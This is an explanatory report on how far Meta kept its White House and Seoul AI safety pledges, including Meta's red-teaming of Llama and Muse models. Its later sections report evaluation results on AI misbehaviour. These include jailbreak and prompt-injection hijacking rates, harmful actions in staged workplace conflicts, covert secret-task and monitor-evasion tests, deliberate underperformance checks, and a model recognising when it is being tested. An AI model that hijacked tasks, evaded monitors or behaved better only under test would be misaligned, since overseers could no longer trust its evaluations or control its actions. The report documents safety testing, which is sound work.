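# Meta's Record on Its 2023 White House and 2024 Seoul AI Safety Commitments

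## What did Meta promise, and which of its models were covered?

Meta Platforms, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, is one of the world's larger developers of artificial intelligence (AI) and has twice made public promises to governments about how it will develop it. On 21 July 2023 it joined Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Microsoft and OpenAI in making eight voluntary commitments to President Joe Biden's White House. On 21 May 2024, at an AI safety summit in Seoul, Meta and 15 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced. Both sets deal with testing models, guarding them against theft and telling the public about them. In Seoul the companies also promised to hold back any model whose risks they could not control.

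Such promises fit Meta less well than most other signatories, because for much of the time since 2023 it has released its best models for free download. Several pledges make most sense for a company that keeps its model on its own servers.

### Open and closed models

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT consists mostly of billions of numbers, called weights, which a training program adjusts bit by bit until the model predicts text well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. They can also change it by training it a little more, for instance until it stops refusing dangerous requests.

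In a closed release, the developer keeps the weights private, and people use the model through an app or an API (an interface that lets other software send requests to the model). The developer can then watch for misuse, cut off a customer or fix a fault quickly. In an open release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. Researchers can inspect the model and small firms can adapt it without depending on the developer's servers, but the developer cannot monitor, fix or recall the copies. Meta has long thought this trade-off worthwhile. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes open releases as "part of how safety work advances across the field" and acknowledges that they raise considerations of their own.

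Checks before an open release matter more because nobody can undo the release. The best known is red-teaming, which means testing a model by trying to make it do harm or fail. For example, a tester with a biology degree might spend days trying to get a model to explain how to grow a pathogen, and record how much it helped.

Meta's main models since 2023 are these:

| Date | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
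| 18 July 2023 | Llama 2 | Open |
| 18 April 2024 | Llama 3 | Open |
| 23 July 2024 | Llama 3.1, with a largest version of 405 billion parameters (weights), known as 405B | Open |
| 5 April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick | Open |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed |
| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer, a small model of 30 billion parameters | Open |
| 2 September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed at launch |
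| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | Closed |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Open |

Muse Spark was the first flagship since Llama 2 whose weights Meta did not release. The week Muse Spark Open was released, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said "We will generally not open-source our most powerful models", citing both safety and capabilities, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*. Muse Spark Open, which came out three days after Muse Wonder, fits that policy because it is the older Muse Spark 1.2 with its weights published, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). Meta therefore signed both sets of commitments as an open developer but is now subject to them as a mostly closed one, at least for its most powerful models.

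### The two texts

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, which Meta agreed to in 2023, gives each pledge a headline and a paragraph of detail. In the opening paragraphs of the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies affirm a list of "current best practices" that repeats the eight White House headlines in the same order and nearly the same words. Eight numbered paragraphs follow, and most of their content was new.

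| Subject | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems" | Repeated, "for severe and novel threats" |
| Sharing information | "information sharing among companies and governments" | Repeated, without naming the recipients |
| Securing weights | "protect proprietary and unreleased model weights" | Repeated |
| Reports from outsiders | "Incent third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities" | Repeated |
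| Marking AI content | "enable users to understand if audio or visual content is AI-generated" | Repeated, without the mention of watermarks |
| Public reports | "capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use" | Repeated, without the mention of fairness and bias |
| Research | "Prioritize research on societal risks posed by AI systems" | Repeated |
| Public benefit | "help address society's greatest challenges" | Repeated |
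| Risk assessment (I) | Only as part of red-teaming | "across the AI lifecycle, including before deploying that model or system" |
| Thresholds (II) | None | Set levels at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable" |
| Safeguards (III) | None | Articulate "how risk mitigations will be identified and implemented" |
| Stopping (IV) | None | "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards fall short |
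| Investment (V) | Research on safety in general | "Continually invest" in the ability to do I to IV |
| Governance (VI) | None | "internal accountability and governance frameworks" |
| Transparency (VII) | Reports on models | "public transparency on the implementation of the above" |
| Outsiders' role (VIII) | None | Explain "how, if at all, external actors" take part |
| Safety framework | None | Publish one "by the upcoming AI Summit in France" |

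The pledges that the companies repeated in Seoul were less detailed than the 2023 versions. In 2023 the companies promised a red-teaming regime that drew on "independent domain experts" and paid significant attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, models that control physical systems or copy themselves, and bias. In 2024 they repeated the general promise to red-team but left out the list of risks. Readers therefore still need the White House text to know what counts as adequate red-teaming.

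The third pledge covers "proprietary and unreleased" weights, so publishing weights does not break it. The White House's fact sheet for the announcement, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), allows for open release, saying that weights should be released "only when intended and when security risks are considered". Meta could therefore publish a model if it meant to and had considered the security risks first.

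The Seoul commitments added a procedure for managing severe risk. A company sets a written threshold in advance for how much severe risk it will tolerate, with examples of situations that would exceed it. It then measures each model's risk, applies safeguards, and estimates the risk that remains. Work can continue if that estimate is below the threshold, but the company stops if no safeguard can bring it below. The company also publishes this procedure as a safety framework before the next summit, which France held in Paris in February 2025.

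The stopping rule (paragraph IV) goes further than anything in the White House text because it applies to developing a model as well as releasing one. Meta could not build a model that was too dangerous, even if it never planned to release it. But the rule is weaker than it first looks, because the companies make the final judgement. They are to proceed "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds", and they also choose the thresholds. They should take advice from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate".

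The harder part for an open developer is in paragraph I, under which risk assessments should consider how well safeguards work against "foreseeable use and misuse". If Meta publishes a model's weights, someone could foreseeably train the safeguards out. An assessment that counted such a model's refusals as strong protection would be hard to reconcile with that wording.

### The scope clause

Five of the eight White House pledges are narrower than their headlines suggest. A clause before the list limits commitments that mention particular models to those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The drafters included no Meta models in their examples of that frontier, which were OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and, for images, OpenAI's DALL-E 2.

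The detailed paragraphs on red-teaming, securing weights, reports from outsiders, marking AI content and public reports all include the words "in scope" or "within scope". The other three, on sharing information, research on societal risks and public benefit, do not, and they applied to Meta regardless of what it released.

In September 2023 eight more companies signed, and the administration rewrote the scope clause for them. Under the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the pledges cover any model that outperforms the signing company's "current most advanced model". This covers far more models, since nearly every new flagship outperforms its predecessor. It is unclear whether the new wording also applied to the first seven companies. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) write that the White House "modified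 the scope of the commitments", which suggests the change applied to every company. But Meta signed the July version, and nothing in the September document amends it.

Even the July wording has two readings, and they diverge widely. "Current" might mean current on 21 July 2023, so that GPT-4 and the other named models set a fixed threshold, which Meta was bound to pass eventually as AI developed. Or it might mean current whenever a company releases a model, in which case the threshold moves with the best model on the market. The table applies both readings, the September wording and the Seoul definition (discussed later) to Meta's models.

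| Model | July text, fixed bar | July text, moving bar | September text | Seoul text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Outside | Outside | Inside, but for its date | Released earlier |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Probably inside | Outside | Inside | Inside, by Meta's own account |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Probably inside | Outside | Probably inside | Doubtful |
| Muse Spark | Inside | Outside | Inside | Doubtful |
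| Muse Wonder | Inside | Arguable | Inside | Inside, by Meta's own account |
| Muse Spark Open | Inside | Outside | Outside | Doubtful |

The White House pledges on testing and reporting clearly did not cover Llama 2, because they concern new releases and Meta had published the model three days before the ceremony. Llama 2 was also not capable enough to qualify. In Meta's own technical paper, it scored 68.9% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam that was then the standard benchmark, against 86.4% for GPT-4.

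Llama 3.1 405B is the first model whose coverage depends on how the commitment is read. At launch, Meta reported a score of 88.6% on the same exam, compared with 85.4% for a version of GPT-4, 88.7% for OpenAI's newer GPT-4o and 88.3% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One exam cannot settle which model is more powerful "overall", but Meta's other results also put it ahead of the GPT-4 of 2023 and about level with the leading models of 2024. It was therefore covered if the commitment compares new models with those of 2023, but not if it compares them with the best models at the time of release.

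Llama 4 repeats the pattern. Meta claimed that Maverick beat GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, but by April 2025 OpenAI and Google both had stronger models. Meta also previewed Behemoth, a much larger model that it was still training, and said that it outscored some leading rivals on several science and mathematics tests. The pledge on securing weights is about unreleased models, so a model like Behemoth can matter here even if it never comes out.

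The first Muse Spark also trailed. Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, reported that Meta's own figures put it fourth on one index, at 52 against 57 for the leaders. Meta's claims had grown by September, when Wang called Muse Spark 1.3 better than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at coding, according to Constantin (2026), in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. He also called it competitive with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which is a weaker claim than calling it more powerful than Fable.

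That leaves Muse Wonder as the only model with a real chance of meeting the moving threshold. Meta's launch post, *Muse Wonder* (2026), claims state-of-the-art results for personal and professional agents, memory and coding. Fried (2026) wrote in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* that Meta's published benchmarks showed the new models "topping or matching" the latest from OpenAI and Anthropic. It is unclear whether a model that leads in some fields and ties in others is "overall more powerful" than any rival, because the drafters gave no measure.

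If the moving bar is the right one, five of the eight pledges may have required nothing of Meta for more than three years. Meta could have released Llama 3.1 405B with no red-teaming and no report without breaking them. This reading is defensible, because the list of models begins with "e.g." and the "industry frontier" moves over time. But it would oddly bind only a company that had just overtaken all the others, so one that always came a close second could ignore the pledges indefinitely. The fixed bar has the opposite fault, since it would now cover quite modest models.

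The White House's public fact sheet leaves out the scope clause. In it, the companies commit to "security testing of their AI systems before their release", with no condition about how powerful the systems are. If Meta had skipped the tests on a less powerful model, it would have complied with the full text of the commitments but broken the pledge as the government announced it that day, with Meta's representatives present.

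The Seoul text largely closes this gap for later models. It applies to "frontier AI", defined as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". The Seoul signatories reaffirmed all eight White House headlines under that definition, so since 21 May 2024 all eight have applied to models that match the best as well as those that exceed it. Llama 3.1 405B came out two months later, and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, introduced it as the first open model at the frontier level, so Meta can hardly argue that the commitments didn't cover it. The same goes for Muse Wonder, which Wang described to Fried as one of the "true frontier models".

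Llama 4 and the first Muse Spark are harder to place, as each was near the frontier but not clearly level with it. Nobody defined how close a model must come to "match" it, either. Wang and colleagues, who scored the signatories on their public record, avoided the problem by judging each company on its flagship model, whether or not that model met the clause. They justify this partly by saying, mistakenly, that the September text names several companies' flagships, when only the July text does. The choice is still sensible, because a strict test would have left them with almost nothing to score.

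### No monitor and no penalty

Neither set of commitments appoints anyone to check on the companies or attaches consequences to breaking a promise. Wang and colleagues call the lack of a monitor a key design flaw of the White House pledges, because the public had no way to learn whether companies had kept their promises. They also warn that a signature can create an illusion of action. The Biden administration said in 2023 that it would "continue to remind these companies of their responsibilities", but it left office in January 2025.

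The Seoul signatories at least promised to report on themselves, but with a large exception for anything that would increase risk or reveal "sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* pointed out this limit at the time. Signatories should still share the fuller details with trusted actors such as their home governments. For Meta that means the US government, and outsiders would not see what was shared. The promise to explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part is even weaker, since a company could keep it by stating that they take no part.

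In a statement carried by Computer Weekly, Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award-winning computer scientist who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the Seoul commitments, particularly their promise to halt extremely risky models. He added that the pledge "will obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

### Has the law taken over?

The companies "intend" the White House pledges to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The Seoul text has no such clause, but its signatories may change their approach as the science develops, as long as they say so publicly and give their reasons.

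The EU and the United States now both have some binding rules. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep documentation for the AI Office. Article 53 exempts genuinely free and open models from some of this documentation, but Constantin explains that every obligation applies to models with "systemic risk", whatever their licence. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and Meta reported 3.8 × 10^25 for Llama 3.1 405B. Developers of such models must test them adversarially, assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The European Commission can fine a company 3% of its worldwide turnover. Meta declined to sign the code of practice that details these duties, but the duties still apply to it.

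In Constantin's reading, the European exemption rewards Meta's current practice of keeping its strong models closed and its weaker ones open. That may be too generous to Meta, because the exemption requires a truly free licence and Meta released Muse Spark Open under its own licence with what it calls "limited commercial terms".

In the United States, the nearest equivalent is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. The law applies to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained, or begun training, a model with over 10^26 operations. Meta easily exceeds the revenue threshold and very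 probably exceeds the computing threshold too, since it trained Muse Wonder at a data centre that draws about a gigawatt.

SB 53 resembles the Seoul commitments but adds fines, and it leaves much to the companies. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says the law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, then empowers public bodies to verify their claims. For example, a developer must describe how it uses outside evaluators but need not use any. In November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom proposed adding baseline safety standards and mandatory third-party oversight, according to *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), but this is only a proposal so far. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute,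 2026) groups under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Congress has passed no comparable law. *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*, a September 2026 briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that the three states wrote their laws so that developers could one day satisfy some duties by meeting equivalent federal standards. Those standards would be the natural trigger for the clause in the White House text, since the administration that drafted it was promising at the time to pursue bipartisan federal legislation.

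State and European law overlap with the pledges on severe-risk testing, the security of weights, incident reports and model documentation. They overlap much less with the pledges on paying outsiders to find flaws and using frontier AI to address cancer and climate change. The better reading is that all eight pledges still stand, because the clause applies to them as a package and no regulation yet covers the whole package. Meta could argue instead that the overlapping pledges lapsed one by one as these laws arrived.

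## How can outsiders tell whether Meta kept a pledge?

No official body monitors the pledges, so outsiders mostly read what Meta has published or ask the company directly. Researchers and journalists have tried both for the White House commitments. The results are useful, but less certain than a percentage score makes them look.

### Scoring what companies publish

The fullest attempt to check is a study by Wang and colleagues, four researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford, published in the proceedings of an AI ethics conference in October 2025. They scored the 15 companies that signed the White House commitments in 2023 and Apple, which signed in July 2024.

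The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the White House text. For the pledge on reports from outsiders, for example, one indicator was whether the company had set up bounties, contests or prizes for people who find flaws, and the other was whether it had added its AI systems to an existing bug bounty. A company got one point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met, and zero for each of the others.

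The documents were blog posts, technical papers, policies and model cards (the fact sheets that developers publish with a model), all gathered by 31 December 2024. The researchers also searched Perplexity, an AI search engine, for every company and indicator to catch anything they had missed. They ignored leaks, news reports and outside tests because they thought companies should control their own scores through what they choose to publish. For indicators about a particular model, they used Meta's model card for Llama 3.3, an open model released that December.

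Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%. They call this substantial agreement, but a little over half of the combinations ultimately earned a point, and two people awarding points at random at that rate would agree about half the time. All four researchers settled the other 117 scores by discussion, about seven per company. They attribute much of the disagreement to the commitments' vague wording. A difference of a point or two between companies therefore doesn't mean much.

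Meta scored 20 out of 30 (66.7%), level with Amazon and behind OpenAI (83.3%), Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). The average was 53.3%, according to the results section of the published paper, though the abstract gives 54% and a longer version of the paper gives 52.3%. Meta's total is the same in both versions.

The longer version by Wang and colleagues also lists Meta's 30 scores one by one. The averages in this table come from that version.

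| Commitment | Meta's points | Meta | Average company | Where Meta lost points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 2 of 3 | 67% | 35% | Covering every listed risk |
| Sharing information | 3 of 4 | 75% | 50% | Sharing with governments |
| Securing weights | 0 of 3 | 0% | 17% | All three indicators |
| Reports from outsiders | 1 of 2 | 50% | 34% | New bounties or prizes |
| Marking AI content | 4 of 4 | 100% | 92% | None |
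| Public reports | 5 of 7 | 71% | 64% | Societal risks; results of adversarial tests |
| Research on societal risks | 3 of 4 | 75% | 55% | Empowering trust and safety teams |
| Society's greatest challenges | 2 of 3 | 67% | 35% | Helping citizens understand AI |

Meta did better than the average company on everything except securing weights. Its entire gap with OpenAI, the top scorer, comes from the first four commitments, which cover testing, sharing information, security and reports from outsiders. OpenAI got 11 out of 12 points on those, and Meta got 6. On the last four, which are about public trust, both companies got 14 out of 18.

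Meta's total depends a lot on which commitments one counts and how much each is worth. It scored 50% on the first four commitments alone. Leaving out weight security, which outsiders can hardly observe, gives it 20 points out of 27, or 74%. Counting all eight commitments equally gives it 63%. None of these is clearly the right method. In the original scoring, public reports count for seven points and reports from outsiders for only two, mainly because the White House listed more things that a public report should contain.

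Some of the scoring is also odd. Companies whose flagship models produce no audio or images got full scores for marking AI content, which is partly why the average is so high. The White House text lets a company either set up a new bounty scheme or add its AI systems to an existing one, but the scoring has a separate indicator for each. Meta added its systems to an existing scheme and lost a point for not setting up a new one, which the pledge arguably never required. Membership of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for sharing safety information, was enough to earn two of the four points for sharing information, and the six top scorers were the forum's six members.

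### What a zero means

A zero means the researchers found no public document good enough to show that the company had kept that part of the pledge. Meta may not have kept it, or may have kept it without saying so. The researchers could also have missed the evidence, since they say companies often take documents down or bury them deep in their websites.

Wang and colleagues accept that only the sixth commitment, on public reports, obliged companies to publish anything. They still think it is fair to score silence as failure, because the companies made these promises publicly and prominently, say they favour transparency, and could each raise their score by publishing more. Secrecy is easiest to justify for weight security, since a detailed description of the defences could help a thief. Even there, the researchers point out, at least one company met each of the three indicators, so some disclosure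 must be possible.

This is a good argument that Meta should publish more, but it does not show that a score of zero means Meta broke a promise. A lack of public evidence counts against Meta only to the extent that keeping the pledge would have produced some. If Meta promised to publish a report and nobody can find it, Meta has not kept that promise. A bug bounty is nearly as easy to judge, because it only works if people know about it, although Inflection ran a closed one for invited researchers. But Meta could guard its weights well or badly without outsiders noticing any difference.

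The points Meta did get also need some caution. The researchers gave credit for useful steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta got its child-protection point for working with Thorn, a charity that fights child sexual abuse, and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, but the researchers note in the same passage that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. They also used only what companies disclosed about themselves, so a point usually means that Meta described its actions convincingly, not that anyone checked them.

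The study's evidence is also nearly two years old. Llama 4, the Muse models and all of Meta's safety frameworks came after the cut-off. The researchers also did not score the Seoul commitments.

### Asking the companies

In July 2024, a year after the White House ceremony, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories what they had done about each commitment. Meta replied, as did every other company except Inflection. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, Heikkilä found evidence of technical work such as red-teaming and watermarking, and of investment in safety research, but less evidence of information sharing, reports from outsiders and public reports. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, another review from the first anniversary, called adherence "patchy".

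A company that answers questions can reveal unpublished information, but it chooses what to mention. Heikkilä had only brief replies from companies and comments from outside researchers. Wang and colleagues say their findings largely agree with hers, which is mildly reassuring because the methods differ, though both depend on what companies say about themselves.

The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, tried again in December 2024, asking companies that had signed the White House commitments, the AI Elections Accord or both what they had done to keep their promises. The accord, which Meta had also signed, is a February 2024 agreement to limit deceptive AI content in elections. Five of the original White House signatories answered: Amazon (2025), Google, Inflection, Microsoft and OpenAI. Google, Inflection and OpenAI went through the eight White House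 commitments one at a time. The Center published no reply from Meta.

One of those replies suggests that a company can score zero because it has not published what it does. Wang and colleagues gave both Inflection and Meta no points for weight security. On 16 January 2025, about two weeks after the study's cut-off, Inflection told the Brennan Center that it encrypted its model weights and that only authorised staff with extra background checks could handle them. Readers may doubt this claim, but it could have earned points if Inflection had published it before the cut-off. Meta may also have had protections it had not published, and the Center's letter gave it an easy chance to describe them.

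In the end, the Brennan Center rated companies only on the election accord, so it has no score for Meta on the White House pledges, but its method is a useful comparison. Its report *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) uses three ratings, all based on what companies reported: met, partly met, and "failure to report/no progress". The last rating does not distinguish silence from inaction, much like Wang and colleagues' zero. The Center's separate account of its method, *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), explains that it assumed good faith and did not use outside information to check companies' claims. The Center also concluded that outsiders often could not verify progress, even where companies reported a lot of it.

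### Four verdicts

Outsiders can judge whether Meta kept a particular pledge by comparing the pledge's wording with the evidence and reaching one of four verdicts. This is more useful than an overall percentage.

| Verdict | Meaning | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Met | Public evidence shows that Meta did what the pledge's words ask | A specific account, from Meta or anyone else, of the things the pledge asks for |
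| Missed | Public evidence shows that Meta did not do what the pledge's words ask | An admission, an outside finding, or the absence of something Meta promised to publish |
| Reinterpreted | Meta says it complied, but by reading the pledge in a way that fits open release and departs from its plain sense | Meta's claim to have complied, and wording in the pledge that the claim does not fit |
| Unverifiable | Public evidence cannot show whether Meta complied | Silence or general assurances about something Meta could have done in private |

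Outsiders have to accept Meta's own documents as evidence, because otherwise they could show that hardly any company had kept any of these pledges. But the documents should be specific enough that outsiders could disprove them if they were false. For example, a report that names the tests, the testers and the results is specific enough, unlike a statement that Meta takes security seriously. Wang and colleagues also complain that several companies' accounts of their own compliance are too vague.

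A score of zero in the study is enough to rate a pledge "missed" only if Meta promised to publish something and still hasn't. For other pledges, that rating requires positive evidence that Meta fell short. Meta may have met some parts of a pledge and missed others, and any overall verdict should make that clear.

"Reinterpreted" is the verdict most open to abuse, since a critic could apply it to anything Meta did differently from its competitors. Publishing Llama's weights does not qualify, because the pledge on securing weights did not prohibit it. A better candidate is Meta's claim that it kept the pledge on sharing information by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues rejected that claim. They credited the material toward the pledge on public reports, but for the pledge on sharing they counted only information that went beyond what was already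 public.

Meta's flagship models count as covered in all four verdicts, as they do in Wang and colleagues' work. However, the narrowest reading of the scope clause would exempt most of these models from several White House pledges.

"Unverifiable" means that outsiders cannot tell whether Meta kept or missed a pledge. Meta could often change that label by publishing more. Anthropic, for instance, has a web page that lists each of its voluntary commitments beside what it has done about it. Wang and colleagues recommend that every major AI company do the same, although they add that the page does not prove that Anthropic has met their standard.

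## Did Meta red-team its models before release?

Meta says it tested its main Llama and Muse models for dangerous behaviour before release, usually with outside help. It is less clear whether Meta tested for every risk it had promised to cover, or whether its tests mean much for an open model that anyone can alter.

The White House pledge committed Meta to internal and external testing that covered biological, chemical and radiological weapons, hacking, tool use (including control of physical equipment), self-replication and societal risks such as bias.

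Wang and colleagues credited Meta with both kinds of testing. They did not credit it with covering all the risks, because they found no evidence that it had tested for self-replication or the effects of tool use, and its work on weapons and hacking could not make up for the missing items.

### The Llama models

According to Meta's technical paper, more than 350 people red-teamed Llama 2, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud, law and civil rights. They wrote prompts meant to draw out harmful answers, Meta retrained the model on the results, and the testers tried again. On the smallest version, successful attacks fell from 1.8 to 0.45 per tester per hour.

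In a statement for Britain's AI Safety Summit that October, Meta (2023) described the testers as employees, contract workers and external vendors. It said it had specifically tested whether Llama 2 could help people make nuclear, biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and that the findings were "marginal" and had been dealt with. It did not say how many trials it ran or what it meant by "marginal".

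Meta also counted the DEF CON hacking convention as external red-teaming, because more than 2,500 hackers attacked its model and several competitors' models there. But DEF CON took place in August 2023, after Meta had published Llama 2's weights on 18 July, so nothing the hackers found could have affected the release. The outside vendors are better evidence that Meta used external testers before the release.

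Meta went further with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Its paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes two studies of uplift, meaning how much a model helps someone do harm beyond what they could do with other resources.

In the hacking study, 62 Meta employees, half of them experienced in offensive security, attacked a simulated company network. They worked first with only the internet and then with the 405B model as well. The model gave them no significant advantage. Meta also had its models attack a machine without human help, in 20 runs with the 70B model and 23 with the 405B. The models found open ports and running services but never broke in.

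In the weapons study, teams of two spent six hours planning a fictitious biological or chemical attack. Participants had either no formal scientific training or a moderate amount. The control teams could use only the web, while the others also had a Llama model connected to web search, hundreds of scientific papers and software for running code. Specialists scored each plan for accuracy, detail and likelihood of success, and the teams with Llama did not do significantly better.

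This is a good design because it compares what people can do with the model to what they can do without it. However, Meta did not publish the number of teams, and a small trial can easily miss a real effect. Even the hacking study, with 62 people, could have missed a moderate effect.

The same paper suggests that Wang and colleagues' criticism is a little harsh on tool use. Meta's red team tried to misuse the model's tools, for instance by hiding a harmful request among several harmless ones, and the models in the weapons study also had tools. But Meta did not describe any test of control over physical equipment or mention self-replication.

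Meta published much less about its testing of Llama 4 in April 2025. The model card lists expert-designed tests on chemical and biological weapons, further red-teaming on the same subject, and tests of whether the models could automate cyberattacks and exploit security flaws. Meta concluded that the models would not plausibly enable a catastrophic cyberattack. The card does not give scores or the number of testers or trials for any of these tests, so readers cannot check the conclusion.

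### The Muse models

The record improved greatly in 2026. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, covers chemical and biological weapons, hacking and a new area, loss of control, meaning AI systems that people can no longer reliably supervise or correct. Meta says it ran the tests before launching the model, but the report came out 20 days after the launch, judging by the date on Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark*. A small share of Meta's users had early versions before the final assessment, though Meta had already run preliminary tests and switched on its chemical and biological safeguards for them.

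The biology results are the most worrying. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of practical laboratory problems, Muse Spark scored 49.7%, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Llama 4 Maverick scored 26.1% on the same test, according to Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026). Expert virologists averaged about 22% when researchers introduced the test, shortly after Llama 4 came out. Meta decided it could not rule out that Muse Spark would contribute substantially to an attack if released without safeguards, although such scores do not show that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen.

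Meta also tested the model on obstacles that an attacker would face in acquiring, producing and delivering a weapon. Muse Spark scored 66.7% on chemical threats, 50.0% on biological threats and 92.0% on carrying out an operation. One of three unnamed open models scored 53.3%, 56.3% and 92.0% on the same tests, so by this measure Muse Spark added only modestly to what people could already download. The newer tests cover more ground, but they are less direct evidence of uplift because Meta's list of chemical and biological tests appears to contain no trial with human participants like the one for Llama 3.1.

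With safeguards on, the model refused 98.0% of the dangerous requests in a biology test called BioTIER, compared with 95.4% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 75.4% for GPT-5.4. But it was easier to manipulate over a long conversation than the other two. When another AI model adapted its attacks over several turns, 44.6% succeeded, compared with 31.7% against Claude and 37.6% against GPT-5.4.

To assess the risk of loss of control, Meta checked whether Muse Spark could speed up AI research beyond the company's ability to evaluate it, whether it underperformed on purpose, and whether it could evade automated monitoring. On SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a secret task alongside its assigned one, Muse Spark scored 8.8%, compared with 9.2% for Claude and 0.8% for GPT-5.4. Meta judged these abilities too weak to threaten its oversight.

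Several outside groups took part. Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI systems, ran its own alignment tests. Another team of human red-teamers found a handful of ways around the safeguards, and Meta fixed most of them in its Meta AI assistant before launch. The security company Gray Swan tested whether hidden instructions in web pages or files could hijack the model. For Muse Spark Contemplating, a version that reasons for longer using several agents at once, Meta named Deloitte, Faculty, Frontier Design and SecureBio as consultants on biological and chemical risk. Their work included designing tests and interpreting the results.

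Meta tested Contemplating less thoroughly. It ran a subset of the original tests in June and assumed that the model's practical hacking ability matched Muse Spark's, because people could use it only through a chat window and could not connect their own tools. That assumption is reasonable for a chat product but would not be for a model that developers could connect to other software.

Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) covers a release of that kind. In July Meta offered Muse Spark 1.1 to outside developers through an API, and it retested the model with that access in mind. The table takes its figures for both versions from Meta's later report.

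| Test | What the score measures | Muse Spark | Muse Spark 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Correct answers | 49.7% | 52.0% |
| Cybench | Hacking challenges solved on the first attempt | 65.4% | 92.9% |
| BioTIER | Dangerous biology requests refused | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| StrongREJECT v2 | Attacks that got past the safeguards | 25.2% | 0.5% |
| AgentDojo | Hidden instructions that hijacked the model | 11.9% | 0.7% |
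| Agentic Misalignment | Harmful actions in staged workplace conflicts | 47.7% | 1.1% |

Muse Spark 1.1 was therefore much better at hacking but much harder to misuse. It still did poorly on the most realistic hacking tests, scoring 0.5% on CyScenarioBench, compared with 26.0% for GPT-5.5. Comparisons between the two reports need care because Meta presumably changed how it ran the StrongREJECT test. The original Muse Spark's figure is 44.6% in the first report and 25.2% in the second.

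There is less evidence for Muse Wonder, Meta's most capable model. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* that the model card includes assessments of hacking, chemical and biological misuse, and loss of control. Meta said at the October launch that a full report with more safety evaluations would be available "soon", but it does not appear to have published the report by early December. Meta clearly did some testing before release, but it is less clear how much of it outsiders did.

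### When a model recognises a test

Apollo told Meta that Muse Spark had the highest rate of evaluation awareness Apollo had observed, meaning that the model often wrote, while working through a task, that it was probably being tested. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its good results are weaker evidence of how it will behave with real users.

In a follow-up, Meta found that Muse Spark voiced such suspicions in 19.8% of samples from publicly available benchmarks but only 2.0% of samples from Meta's private tests. One likely reason is that text from public benchmarks ends up in training data. When Meta prompted models to judge whether they were in a test, Muse Spark scored 42.9%, close to GPT-5.4's 43.8% and far below Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 90.4%. Muse Spark may therefore be unusual mainly in how readily it mentions its suspicions.

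Meta then looked for effects on behaviour and found some in 3 of 20 evaluations. None of the three concerned dangerous capabilities or affected the decision to launch. In Meta's private tests of dangerous capabilities, the model almost never mentioned being tested. Meta concedes that a sufficiently sophisticated model could make the whole evaluation look credible, and that tests of behaviour alone cannot rule this out.

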